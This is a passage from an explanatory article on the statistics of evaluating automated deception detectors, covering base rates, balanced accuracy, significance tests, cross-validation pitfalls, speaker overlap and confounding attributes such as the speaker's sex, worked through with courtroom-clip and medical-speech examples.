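This is close to what Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculated for iBorderCtrl. Its developers reported that the software recognised 73.66% of deception and 75.55% of truthfulness. Those averages come from only nine pairs of people, and the results for individual liars ranged from 10% to 100%. Taking the averages at face value, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik found that if 5% of travellers lied, 13.69% of the accusations would be right, or about one in seven. If one traveller in 1,000 lied, 0.3% would be right. Half would be right only if about a quarter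 of travellers lied.

If 5% of travellers lie, 98.2% of the software's "truthful" answers would be right. But 95% of travellers are truthful to begin with, so a "truthful" answer raises the probability that a traveller is truthful by only about three percentage points.

A stricter threshold can make a larger share of accusations correct. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) lists the test's accuracy, the threshold for a positive result and the base rate as the three factors that determine how often a screening test makes each kind of error. Suppose that with a higher threshold the invented detector catches 30% of liars and accuses 2% of truth-tellers. It would then accuse 15 liars and 19 truth-tellers, so 44% of its accusations would be right, but it would miss 35 liars instead of about 12.

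The detector's 14% is low, but it is almost three times the base rate, so its accusations carry some information. If women and men both lied 5% of the time, the sex rule's accusations would carry none, because 5% of the women it accused would be lying, the same share as among all travellers.

Group base rates can also make the same detector look far more reliable for one group than for another. If the invented detector worked equally well on both sexes in the courtroom clips, about 84% of its accusations against women would be right, compared with about 52% of those against men. Only 14% of its accusations are right at the border, where its skill is the same.

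### What balanced accuracy repairs

Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always giving the same answer. In Finley's table, where tornadoes take the place of lies, it correctly ranks Finley above a forecaster who never predicts a tornado, who scores 50%. Finley caught 54.9% of the tornadoes and recognised 97.4% of the occasions without one. Averaging these rates gives him a balanced accuracy of 76.1%.

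The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a closely related score within months of Finley's paper. Murphy explains it using a forecaster who receives an infallible answer on some share of occasions and guesses at random on the rest. The random guesses add the same amount to the share of tornadoes caught and to the share of quiet occasions wrongly flagged, so subtracting the second share from the first leaves the infallible share. For Finley, that is 54.9% minus 2.6%, or 52.3%. The score equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 100%, so it corrects for a rare event in the same way.

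Neither measure corrects for an attribute that is tied to the label. In the courtroom clips, the sex rule catches 80.3% of the lies and wrongly flags 45.0% of the truths, so Peirce's score is 35.3%. A detector that classified about a third of the clips with certainty and guessed on the others would get the same score. The sex rule can't classify any individual clip with certainty. It scores well because women supply 80% of the lies and only 45% of the truths, and weighting the two labels equally doesn't change those percentages.

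The problem is worse when the attribute predicts the label more strongly. In von Klinski and colleagues' first dataset, the prompt alone predicted every label. Adding more true answers with ordinary prompts would change the majority baseline, but a rule based only on the prompt would still score perfectly.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't measure how often accusations are right. The invented detector's balanced accuracy is 75% at every base rate, but its accusations are right 75% of the time when half the statements are lies and only 14% of the time when 5% are.

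## Could the accuracy be luck on a small test set?

Guessing often beats 50% on a short test. On ten statements, a coin flip gets seven or more right about 17% of the time, so the invented detector's 70% could easily be luck. On the 121 courtroom clips, guessing would reach 70% less than once in 100,000 attempts. A significance test calculates this probability, called the p-value, which is the chance that guessing alone would score at least as high as the detector did. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

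### The binomial test

The simplest such test treats a guessing detector's answers as independent coin flips, each with probability *p* of being right. The probability of at least *k* right answers out of *n* is

P(at least *k* right) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* from *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* answers out of *n*. For fair guesses *p* is 1/2, and the formula amounts to counting. Ten answers can be right or wrong in 1,024 ways, and 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 176 of those have at least seven right, which gives the 17%.

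For 121 clips, the formula gives 5.1% for 70 or more right answers and 3.4% for 71 or more. A detector therefore needs 71, or 58.7%, to pass at the 5% level. The test is one-sided, meaning that only scores above chance count as evidence. Smaller tests demand much higher scores, as this table calculated from the formula shows:

| Clips in the test | Fewest right answers with p below 5% | Accuracy |
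|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75.0% |
| 24 | 17 | 70.8% |
| 40 | 26 | 65.0% |
| 60 | 37 | 61.7% |
| 121 | 71 | 58.7% |
| 200 | 113 | 56.5% |
| 500 | 269 | 53.8% |

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, published a similar table for neuroscientists, who often try to read a person's intentions from a few dozen brain recordings. They complained that many such studies compared their accuracy with 50% and ignored the sample size. They generated 100 datasets of random numbers, attached arbitrary labels, and ran three standard classifiers on them. With fewer than 100 samples, accuracies reached as high as 70% by chance. Using more or fewer cross-validation folds didn't solve the problem, and neither did repeating the procedure up to 20 times.

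The binomial test assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful when one speaker supplies many of the clips. It also assumes that nobody used the test clips to train the detector or choose its settings.

Finally, when the labels are unbalanced, the chance level *p* should be at least the majority baseline. On the game-show dataset that Lin and colleagues described, always answering "lie" is right 82.2% of the time, and testing that accuracy against 50% gives a p-value of practically zero.

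### The sex rule is significant too

The sex rule is right on 82 of the 121 courtroom clips. If the clips were independent, the calculated probability of doing at least that well by guessing would be about 0.00006. Doubling this p-value gives about 0.0001, still far below 5%. The doubling allows for the possibility that the rule was fitted to the counts, since the opposite rule could have been proposed if the men had lied more.

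A confidence interval shows how precisely the test measures accuracy. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples. For 82 out of 121, the standard Wilson method gives a 95% interval of 59% to 75%. The whole range is above 50%, so random guessing does not plausibly explain the rule's score. The interval would be wider if it accounted for the repeated speakers.

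The test correctly shows that the rule does better than guessing, because the speaker's sex predicts the labels in this dataset. That doesn't mean the rule detects lies. A small p-value is evidence against guessing, but it doesn't distinguish whether the accuracy comes from a deception cue, the speaker's sex, the room, or some mixture.

Ten times as many clips in the same proportions would narrow the confidence interval for the rule's accuracy to about 65% to 70% and make the p-value extremely small, but it would not help tell these explanations apart.

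### Cross-validated scores are less certain

The sex rule needs no training, but most detectors do, and most of the scores on the courtroom clips come from cross-validation. Such scores are less precise than the binomial formula implies. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated classifiers with a true accuracy of about 75%, cross-validated them on datasets of different sizes, and compared each score with the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He summarised the typical errors as follows:

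| Samples | Error of the cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

With 100 samples, the 90% range is about ±10 points, so about one score in 20 is at least 10 points too high. Coin-flip variation alone would give only ±7 points. Much of the rest comes from training, because a classifier that learns from few examples depends heavily on which ones it gets. Varoquaux found errors of about the same size on real brain scans.

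Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so it is about ±9 points for 121 clips. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues reported 75.2% accuracy for their decision tree, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 66% to 84%. That whole range is above chance, but it includes the sex rule's accuracy of 67.8%.

Many papers use the spread of scores across parts of the data as an error bar. This spread is too small because the models tested on the different parts share most of their training data. In Varoquaux's simulations, these error bars were at best about 70% as wide as they should have been.

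The same overlap undermines the binomial test. When software judges each courtroom clip after training on the other 120, any two of the 121 training sets share 119 clips. The resulting classifiers are nearly identical, so their errors are not independent.

Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014) checked the binomial test on random data in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies illustrated in diagnosis*. They generated 10,000 datasets of 100 cases with no link between data and labels, so a sound test at the 5% level should give a significant result in about 5% of them. The binomial test gave significant results in 8% of the datasets when they left out one case at a time. It gave almost none when they trained on half the data, tested on the other half, and averaged ten repetitions. The binomial test can therefore be too lenient or too strict,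 depending on how researchers divide the data.

The choice of statistical test can have serious consequences. Noirhomme and colleagues reanalysed a study that used brain activity to look for signs that 16 patients with severe brain injuries were following instructions. The results for three patients were significant under the binomial test, but only one of these was significant under a permutation test.

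Repeating cross-validation can also lead researchers to count the same evidence several times. Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, simulated brain scans containing only noise and tested each part of the data ten times, paired with a different part each time. When they treated the repetitions as independent trials in a binomial test, 16% of the noise datasets came out significant.

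None of this matters much for a score as far above chance as the sex rule's. Combrisson and Jerbi found that the binomial and permutation tests set similar thresholds on their random data, with the permutation test slightly stricter. Noirhomme and colleagues consider the binomial test valid for a detector trained on one set of clips and scored once on a separate set.

### The ordinary permutation test

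A permutation test doesn't assume that a guessing detector behaves like a coin. It measures how well the same software does when the labels are meaningless:

1. Train and test the detector in the usual way and record its score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the statements. The number of lies and truths stays the same, but the labels now have no systematic link to the statements.
3. Repeat the entire procedure with the shuffled labels, including the training, the choice of settings and the cross-validation, and record the new score.
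4. Do this many times, for instance 999.
5. Count the shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

Adding 1 counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.001.

The invented test has only ten statements, so every arrangement of its labels can be checked. The detector is already trained, so only the test labels need shuffling. The four "lie" labels can fall on the ten statements in 210 ways. The detector answered "lie" five times, and it gets at least seven right whenever three or more of the four labels fall on those five statements. This happens in 55 of the 210 arrangements, for a p-value of 0.26. The binomial test gave 0.17; the results differ because shuffling keeps the number of lies fixed. The rule based on the speaker's room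 got eight right, and it gets at least eight right in 25 of the 210 arrangements, for a p-value of 0.12. Neither score is significant on so few statements.

The permutation test suits cross-validated scores because the shuffled scores come from the same overlapping training sets as the real score. If the overlap makes scores vary more, the shuffled scores vary more too, which raises the threshold for significance. In the experiment by Noirhomme and colleagues, the permutation test found significant results in 4% to 5% of the random datasets, however they divided the data. Schreiber and Krekelberg describe chance as a distribution of values, not a single number. They also found that the test fails if the shuffle assigns labels separately to related samples, such as brain scans taken seconds apart. This is also a concern for clips of the same speaker.

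Shuffling the labels also accounts for the majority baseline. A detector that always answers "lie" on the game-show data scores 82.2% both with the real labels and after every shuffle, so its p-value is 1.

A permutation test doesn't rule out the possibility that the accuracy comes from a trivial attribute. On the courtroom clips, the sex rule gets 82 right because 49 of the 61 "lie" labels belong to clips of women. If the labels were shuffled, an average of about 38 "lie" labels would land on women's clips, and the rule would get about 61 clips right. Fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would put 49 or more "lie" labels on women's clips (calculated from the counts). The rule therefore passes the permutation test about as easily as the binomial test.

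Shuffling the labels separates them from any deception cues, as intended, but also from the speaker's sex. The sex imbalance therefore raises the real score but not the shuffled scores, so a detector that uses only sex looks as though it has learned something about lying. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*, describes the same danger in medicine. If most of the patients in a dataset are men and most of the healthy volunteers are women, a classifier can score very well by telling men from women, without having learned anything about the disease. As a remedy, he examines restricted permutation, which shuffles labels only among people who share the attribute.

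### Small tests miss weak detectors

A small test can also make a working detector look like a guesser. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the detector really is better than chance. It depends on the true accuracy and on the number of clips. The table, calculated from the binomial formula, compares the courtroom dataset with a test on 24 clips, about a fifth of it:

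| True accuracy | Power with 24 clips | Power with 121 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 7% | 17% |
| 60% | 19% | 65% |
| 65% | 36% | 94% |
| 67.8% (the sex rule) | 47% | 99% |

A detector with a true accuracy of 60% would produce a significant result on 121 clips only about two times in three. It would need a little over 200 independent clips to do so nine times in ten. A detector with a true accuracy of 54%, the average for human judges, would need more than 1,300. If weak cues give detectors an accuracy only slightly above 50%, their scores on a dataset the size of Real-life Trial will usually not be significant, so a non-significant score there is poor evidence that a detector doesn't work.

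Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021), in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, report that testing a classifier's accuracy can have less power to detect a difference between two groups than a conventional test of that difference. Accuracy discards information, because an answer counts the same whether the detector's score was 0.51 or 0.99. A more sensitive test would detect weak deception cues more often, but also weak trivial attributes.

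Low power also inflates the scores that reach significance. With 24 clips, the lowest significant score is 70.8%. If the detector's true accuracy is 60%, every significant result overstates it by at least 10 points. Journals tend to publish significant results, so published accuracies should be higher in small studies than in large ones, even when the detectors are equally good.

Brain-scan studies fit this prediction. Varoquaux plotted results from several reviews and found that the reported accuracy often fell as the number of samples rose. This pattern is a reason to distrust a high score from a few dozen cases. It doesn't prove that luck and selective publication inflated the scores in small studies, because, as he notes, larger studies include more varied patients and scanners, which could make prediction harder.

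### The best of many attempts

A p-value describes a single attempt, but researchers usually make many, with different algorithms, features, settings and divisions of the data, and they may report only the best. Ryan's 2024 student project, an attempt to replicate a courtroom detector, shows how much this can matter. It was not peer reviewed, but it reports the relevant numbers in unusual detail.

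Ryan built a simple baseline that adds up a contribution from each word in a transcript. Before training it, he scored it on 100 random divisions of the data. Its settings were still random, so it couldn't have learned anything about lying. Its accuracy averaged 53%, but on individual divisions it ranged from 29.17% (7 of 24 correct) to 70.83% (17 of 24).

A score of 17 out of 24 would look respectable in a paper, and on its own it would be significant. Guessing gets at least 17 right with a probability of 3.2%. But the probability of seeing this at least once in ten independent tries is

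1 − (1 − 0.032)¹⁰ ≈ 0.28.

So more than a quarter of researchers who tried ten random divisions with a useless detector would find at least one such score. Even if the divisions overlap, as Ryan's did, the probability can't exceed ten times 3.2%, or 32%. (Ryan rounds these figures to 3% and 30%.) In 100 tries, we would expect about three such scores.

Ryan suspected that the wide range meant the clips were not independent. The range alone doesn't show that, since 100 sets of 24 coin flips would usually spread at least as widely. The trained baseline gives a better hint. Its scores on ten divisions had a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with about 10 for coin flips. Clips of the same speaker may well tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together, although ten scores are limited evidence.

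With careful methods, the trained baseline averaged 52.08%. Ryan then reported it as a less careful researcher might:

| Practice | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten divisions, with careful methods | 52.08% | – |
| Choosing settings on the test data | 66.67% | 14.59 |
| Reporting the best of ten divisions | 75.00% | 22.92 |

Luck of the ordinary kind could produce most of these gains. If ten people each guessed on 24 different clips, the best of them would average about 66%. Choosing settings on the test data works similarly. Ryan's software tried 20 combinations of settings in each run, and the best of 20 sets of coin flips on 24 clips would average about 69%. (Both averages are calculated from the binomial formula.)

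The failed replication is less informative than these figures, because Ryan's version of the published network scored exactly 50% on every division. His test sets contained equal numbers of lies and truths, so the network probably learned nothing and gave every clip the same answer. When he switched off regularization, which discourages a model from memorising its training data, the average rose to 60%.

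Picking the best of a few train/test splits doesn't explain the network's published accuracy of 83.78%. The original researchers tested on 30% of the clips, and their score matches 31 right answers out of 37. Guessing would do that well about once in 48,000 attempts, so even the best of ten splits would be very unlikely to reach it by chance. Tuning on the test data could have raised the score further, and Ryan notes that the original paper used no separate data for choosing settings. But his own version reached only 76% with all the mistakes he tested combined. Something else probably contributed, possibly a trivial attribute such as the speaker's identity. Even at face value, 31 out of 37 has a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 92%.

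Better-controlled experiments confirm that tuning can produce high scores on random data. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated datasets of 40 samples, each with 6,000 random measurements, and tuned two kinds of classifier on them. They chose the settings with the best cross-validated score and used that same score to estimate accuracy. The estimate exceeded 70% in 18.5% of the datasets for one kind of classifier and in 38% for the other. Guessing on 40 samples would exceed 70% about 0.3% of the time. On new data, the tuned classifiers were no better than chance.

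Varoquaux obtained a similar result with almost 50 common ways of analysing brain scans. He altered the labels of a real dataset so that the scans could no longer predict them. The analyses scored between 44% and 52% with all 12 scanning sessions, but some reached 71% with only four. A researcher who tried them all and published only the best would have reported high accuracy even though the scans could not predict the labels.

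Varma and Simon recommend nested cross-validation. An inner round of cross-validation chooses the settings using only the training data, and an outer round scores the finished classifier on data that wasn't used to choose them. In their simulations, this removed nearly all the bias. A permutation test can also account for selection if it repeats the whole search for the best result after every shuffle.

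When neither is possible, a cruder correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of attempts. The best of Şen and colleagues' 24 results classified 49 of 59 speakers correctly. Against the majority baseline of 59.3%, that score has a p-value of about 0.0001, which is still below 0.01 after multiplying by 24. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage over the baseline. This correction works only when a paper reports the number of attempts, including failed ones.

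## What if the same speaker supplies many of the clips?

The significance tests above treat the 121 courtroom clips as 121 separate pieces of evidence, but only 56 people appear in them, and by Ryan's count two women supply 21 and 12 of the clips. This creates two problems that need different remedies. Clips of the same person tend to resemble each other, so they contain less evidence than the same number of clips of different people. Software trained on clips of a person may also recognise her in the test clips and predict the label she usually had in training.

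### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent clips that would measure accuracy as precisely as the actual clips do. In the extreme case, a detector is either right on all of a speaker's clips or wrong on all of them, so her second clip adds nothing to her first. If *n* is the total number of clips and *m* is the number from each speaker, then

n_eff = *n*² / Σ*m*², summed over the speakers.

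If ten speakers supply ten clips each, the hundred clips count as 10. If one speaker supplies 91 of them and nine others supply one each, they count as only 1.2, because the accuracy depends almost entirely on one person.

In the courtroom dataset, the other 54 speakers share 88 clips. The sum of squares is smallest if they share them as evenly as possible, with two clips each for 34 speakers and one each for 20. The sum is then 21² + 12² + 34 × 2² + 20 × 1² = 741, so n_eff is at most 14,641 / 741, or about 20.

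Real clips usually fall somewhere between full independence and full redundancy. *GYROval* (2026), a study of tests for language models, gives a formula from survey statistics for this, Kish's design effect, which is the factor by which clustering shrinks the sample:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m̄* − 1).

Here *m̄* is the average number of clips per speaker, and ρ is the correlation between results on clips of the same speaker, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). When speakers supply very different numbers of clips, Σ*m*²/*n* should replace the average. For the courtroom clips that raises it from 2.2 to at least 6.1. The table shows what this does to the sex rule's 67.8% accuracy, using the most even spread of clips and a normal approximation:

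| Correlation ρ | Effective number of clips | p-value of the sex rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 121 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.0007 |
| 0.25 | 53 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.06 |

With 20 effective clips, the rule just misses significance, and the 95% interval for its accuracy widens from 59–75% to about 46–84%. The correlation can't be 1, because some suspects supplied both lies and truths, and the rule gets one kind right and the other wrong. But it is probably well above 0, because a guilty verdict tends to give a defendant's clips the same label.

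Repeated speakers don't change the rule's score on these clips, but the link between sex and label may not hold for other defendants and witnesses.

### Resampling and shuffling whole speakers

Researchers can avoid guessing ρ by treating the speaker, not the clip, as the unit. One method is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. For the courtroom clips, each sample would consist of 56 speakers drawn at random, allowing repeats, with all of a speaker's clips included each time that speaker is drawn. The middle 95% of the accuracies from thousands of samples would form the interval. The woman with 21 clips would be absent from about 36% of the samples and appear at least twice in 26% (calculated), so the interval would reflect how much the accuracy depends on her. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, also resamples whole clusters.

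*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula instead. Score each clip *s* = 1 if the detector is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *s̄* be the accuracy. The clustered standard error, which measures how far the accuracy typically strays from its true value, is then

SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*),

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different clips from the same speaker. If a speaker's clips tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

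The formula needs many speakers to be reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that intervals of this kind fail on small clustered tests. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters, and says that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate actually have one of 8% to 12%. The courtroom dataset has 56 speakers, but one of them supplies more than a sixth of the clips, so the formula may be less reliable there than the rule of thumb implies.

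A permutation test can also shuffle labels among speakers, so that all of a person's clips change together. This is easy with Şen and colleagues' verdict-based labels, because each of the 59 speakers has only one label. Eleven of the 24 deceptive speakers are women. Randomly reassigning the 24 "deceptive" labels among the 59 speakers would give at least 11 to women in 27% of shuffles (calculated from the counts). When clip labels were shuffled individually, fewer than one in 10,000 shuffles matched the real imbalance. The results differ partly because the sample of speakers is smaller, and partly because the link between gender and label is weaker when each speaker counts once.

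Tests on language models can have the same problem when many of the answers respond to the same question. If a probe classifies 20 answers to each of 50 questions, its 1,000 results could provide as little information as 50 independent ones.

### Recognising the speaker instead of the lie

A speaker's identity is a trivial attribute that predicts the label if some speakers mostly lie and others mostly tell the truth. One woman appears in 21 of the courtroom clips used by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues. They tested on one clip at a time and trained on the rest, so when they tested a clip of her, the training data contained her other 20. A classifier that recognised her could predict whichever label was most common among those 20.

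Medical researchers have studied this problem closely, because a diagnosis usually applies to all of a patient's recordings. In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) simulated 20 people with 10 to 20 records each, using measurements unrelated to disease. When they split the records at random into training and test sets, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.80. When they kept each person's records in the same set, the AUC fell to 0.57, which was not significantly above chance.

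*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* used a control much like Mambreyan and colleagues' sex classifier. The researchers trained a classifier only to tell people apart by their brain activity, then replaced each predicted identity with that person's diagnosis. This method separated depressed from healthy people with an AUC of 1.000.

The remedy is a speaker-disjoint split, which puts all of a person's clips in either the training set or the test set. The classifier then hasn't learned a label for anyone in the test set. Many researchers don't split their data this way. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier review which found that 28 of 62 diagnostic studies with repeated measurements had divided the records at random.

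### How much can speaker overlap add?

The clearest measurement comes from a similar task, detecting depression from speech. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) used interviews with 189 people, 56 of them depressed. They cut the recordings into 6,545 segments. They then set aside 38 speakers and split those speakers' segments evenly between a test set and a set available for training, with 714 segments in each.

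They then built two training sets of 5,117 segments. One came entirely from the other 151 speakers. In the other, the 714 spare segments from the test speakers replaced 714 of these. The size of the training data and the test itself stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of having heard the test speakers before. These are five of the twelve model versions they tested:

| Model | Accuracy on new speakers | Accuracy with overlap | Speakers identified, with overlap |
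|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec, frozen | 54.06% | 76.75% | 95.94% |
| Wav2Vec, fine-tuned | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| Wav2Vec, fine-tuned to hide identity | 62.36% | 94.78% | 67.25% |
| Wav2Vec-SLS, fine-tuned | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |
| XLSR-eGeMAPS, fine-tuned | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |

The researchers used Wav2Vec, a neural network pretrained on speech, in two versions: one left mostly unchanged ("frozen") and one trained further on the depression data ("fine-tuned"). Changing 14% of the training segments raised the fine-tuned version's accuracy by almost 39 points. The XLSR-eGeMAPS model, which combines a related network with standard voice measurements, could barely identify speakers and gained only 8 points.

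Even 58.74% may be only four points above the majority baseline, which is weak evidence when the segments come from only 38 people. Another version scored 54.76% in both conditions, with exactly the F1 that a constant answer would produce if 54.76% of the test segments had the same label, so 54.76% is presumably the baseline.

The models may have relied on recording conditions as well as, or instead of, voices, since each person gave one interview and the overlapping segments also shared a microphone and a room. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, examined five collections of clinical speech, including this one, and found that classifiers given only silence often matched or beat those given the full audio. Yeh and colleagues removed the background silence, but noise underneath the speech would remain. Whichever the models used, the gain from overlap doesn't reflect a better ability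 to detect depression.

Memorising speakers is especially useful for detecting depression, because each person has a single label. In many lie-detection experiments, everyone both lies and tells the truth, so identity alone predicts little. But having the same speakers in the training and test data may still help, because software can learn how a particular person sounds when lying.

Emotion recognition resembles this second case, since the same actors perform every emotion. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested seven models on three datasets, once with random splits and once with new speakers. Every model did worse on new speakers in every dataset, by 6.9 to 63.1 points. They attribute this to the models memorising speakers, but some of the largest drops have other possible causes. For several models, the random split put altered copies of the same recordings in both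 training and test data. The largest drop came from a dataset of only four actors, which left at most three for training. The two models that used no altered copies lost between 6.9 and 31.4 points, which is a more credible range.

Having the same speakers in the training and test sets doesn't always raise accuracy. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) reports 93.1% accuracy on new speakers and 92.5% with a random split for Speech Commands, a dataset of short spoken words. Memorising voices helps little here because there are about two thousand speakers and the word is plainly audible in each recording.

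### Why did the courtroom replication find no gain?

Ryan found no benefit from speaker overlap either. When he allowed the same speakers in both the training and test sets, accuracy fell by 1.68 points for his simple baseline and by 1.20 points for the network he was replicating.

His models used only transcripts, which lack the faces and voices that make people easy to recognise, although names and case details could still identify a speaker. More importantly, both models had learned almost nothing, so they can't have memorised which speaker had which label.

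A model also had less to memorise about each speaker in the courtroom data, where most speakers have only one or two clips. Yeh and colleagues' overlapping training set contained about 19 segments from each test speaker, on average. The two women with many courtroom clips complicate Ryan's comparison of separated speakers with random splits. He always kept them in the training data when he separated speakers, but his random splits could also put their clips in the test set, so the two conditions tested different mixes of people.

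Finally, the result is imprecise. Ryan averaged scores over ten splits of the data that kept speakers separate and five that did not. The scores varied so much that the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of roughly 10 points (calculated from his standard deviations), so overlap could have added several points without being detected. His experiment is therefore weak evidence about video detectors with scores above 90%, which had much more information about speakers' identities.

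### What new speakers don't fix

With a speaker-disjoint split, a classifier can't rely on recognising individual speakers, but it can still use attributes they share with others. If women in the training data lie more often than men, the classifier can learn to recognise women and label new women as liars. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Little gives the example of a dataset whose healthy people are all younger than its patients. A classifier could learn signs of age rather than illness and still pass a test on new people.

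Splitting the data by speaker also doesn't remove differences in recording conditions. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) used different participants for training and testing, but as Jouaiti and Ma recount, classifiers still reached nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of the recordings. A lie detector could also reach high accuracy from recording conditions alone if most of the lies came from one courtroom and most of the truths from another.

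Little also warns against blaming memorisation for every drop on new speakers. If people differ greatly, a classifier trained without some of them may do worse because it has missed patterns it needs. Shuffling labels by person helps to separate these explanations. Chaibub Neto and colleagues (2019) kept the random split but gave each person a random diagnosis, the same for all of that person's records. The classifier could no longer learn anything about disease, so any score above chance had to come from recognising people. For voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease, the AUCs with shuffled labels centred on 0.95. The real diagnoses gave about the same AUC, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about the disease.

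This check assumes one label per person, so it doesn't directly apply to courtroom speakers who both lied and told the truth. It does apply to Şen and colleagues' version of the data, but they had already tested every speaker with a system trained only on the others. Their system therefore can't have reached 83.05% accuracy by memorising speakers, though it could still have relied on a difference between defendants and witnesses.

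## How can one test whether a detector adds anything to the attribute?

A detector adds something to a trivial attribute if its answers still predict the labels among statements that have the same value of the attribute. On the courtroom clips, this means comparing women's lies with women's truths, and men's lies with men's truths. Everyone in each comparison has the same sex, so sex can't separate the lies from the truths. Testing on new speakers doesn't check this, and neither do the binomial and ordinary permutation tests, which the sex rule passes easily.

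### Three null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is a claim that one tries to refute with a significance test, and three of them matter here. Below, Y is the label, Ŷ is the detector's answer, G is the attribute, ⊥ means "is unrelated to", and the vertical bar means "among statements with the same".

- Ŷ ⊥ Y: the answers are unrelated to the labels. Refuting this shows that the detector does better than guessing.
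- Ŷ ⊥ Y | G: the answers are unrelated to the labels once the attribute is known. Refuting this shows that the detector adds something to the attribute.
- Ŷ ⊥ G | Y: the answers are unrelated to the attribute once the label is known. Refuting this shows that the detector treats the groups differently even when both are lying or both are telling the truth.

A confounder is an attribute that creates a misleading link between the detector's input and the label. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, calls the test of Ŷ ⊥ Y | G the full confounder test because it checks whether the attribute could entirely explain the detector's performance. He calls the test of Ŷ ⊥ G | Y the partial confounder test because it checks whether the attribute has any influence of its own. A significant result counts in the detector's favor in the full test and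 against it in the partial test. Given enough data, a detector that uses both deception cues and sex should get a significant result in both.

The partial test compares women who lied with men who lied, and women who told the truth with men who told the truth. Checking only whether the detector calls women liars more often than men would not show that it relies on sex. Women's clips are more often lies in this dataset, so even a perfect lie detector that ignored sex would call women liars more often.

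### Two detectors with the same score

Two hypothetical detectors, A and B, each classify 82 of the 121 courtroom clips correctly. Detector A uses only the speaker's sex.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Women's lies caught | 49 of 49 | 33 of 49 |
| Women's truths recognised | 0 of 27 | 18 of 27 |
| Men's lies caught | 0 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Men's truths recognised | 33 of 33 | 23 of 33 |
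| Total correct | 82 of 121 | 82 of 121 |

The binomial and ordinary permutation tests give both detectors p-values of roughly 0.0001 or less, so neither test can separate A from B.

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test can. It counts the lies that the detector caught within each group and compares the count with what the detector would catch if its answers were unrelated to the labels in that group. For one group, the expected count is

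lies × "lie" answers / clips,

and the variance, which measures how far luck would typically move the count, is

lies × truths × "lie" answers × "truth" answers / (clips² × (clips − 1)).

Detector B answers "lie" for 42 of the 76 clips of women: 33 lies and 9 truths. It answers "lie" for 18 of the 45 clips of men: 8 lies and 10 truths. The formulas then give:

| | Women | Men | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
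| Lies caught | 33 | 8 | 41 |
| Expected if unrelated | 27.08 | 4.80 | 31.88 |
| Variance | 4.36 | 2.16 | 6.52 |

The test statistic is the squared difference between the sums, divided by the total variance:

χ² = (41 − 31.88)² / 6.52 ≈ 12.8.

If B's answers added no information about the label beyond the speaker's sex, a value this large would occur about four times in 10,000. A common correction for small counts lowers the statistic to 11.4, which changes little. So B's answers do help predict the label even when the speaker's sex is known.

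The test statistic is undefined for detector A. A answers "lie" for all 76 women, so the expected number of women's lies it labels correctly is 49, which is also the observed number. Because it never answers "truth" for a woman, the variance is zero. The difference and the variance are both zero for the men too, so the statistic is 0/0. A gives everyone in a group the same answer, so its answers contain no information about who in that group is lying.

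The partial confounder question uses the same arithmetic with the roles of sex and label exchanged, comparing women with men separately among lies and among truths. Detector B labels 67% of women's lies and 67% of men's lies "lie". It also labels 33% of women's truths and 30% of men's truths "lie". The statistic is 0.05, with a p-value of 0.82, so there is no evidence that B treats the sexes differently. For detector A the statistic is 113, because A's answers depend entirely on sex.

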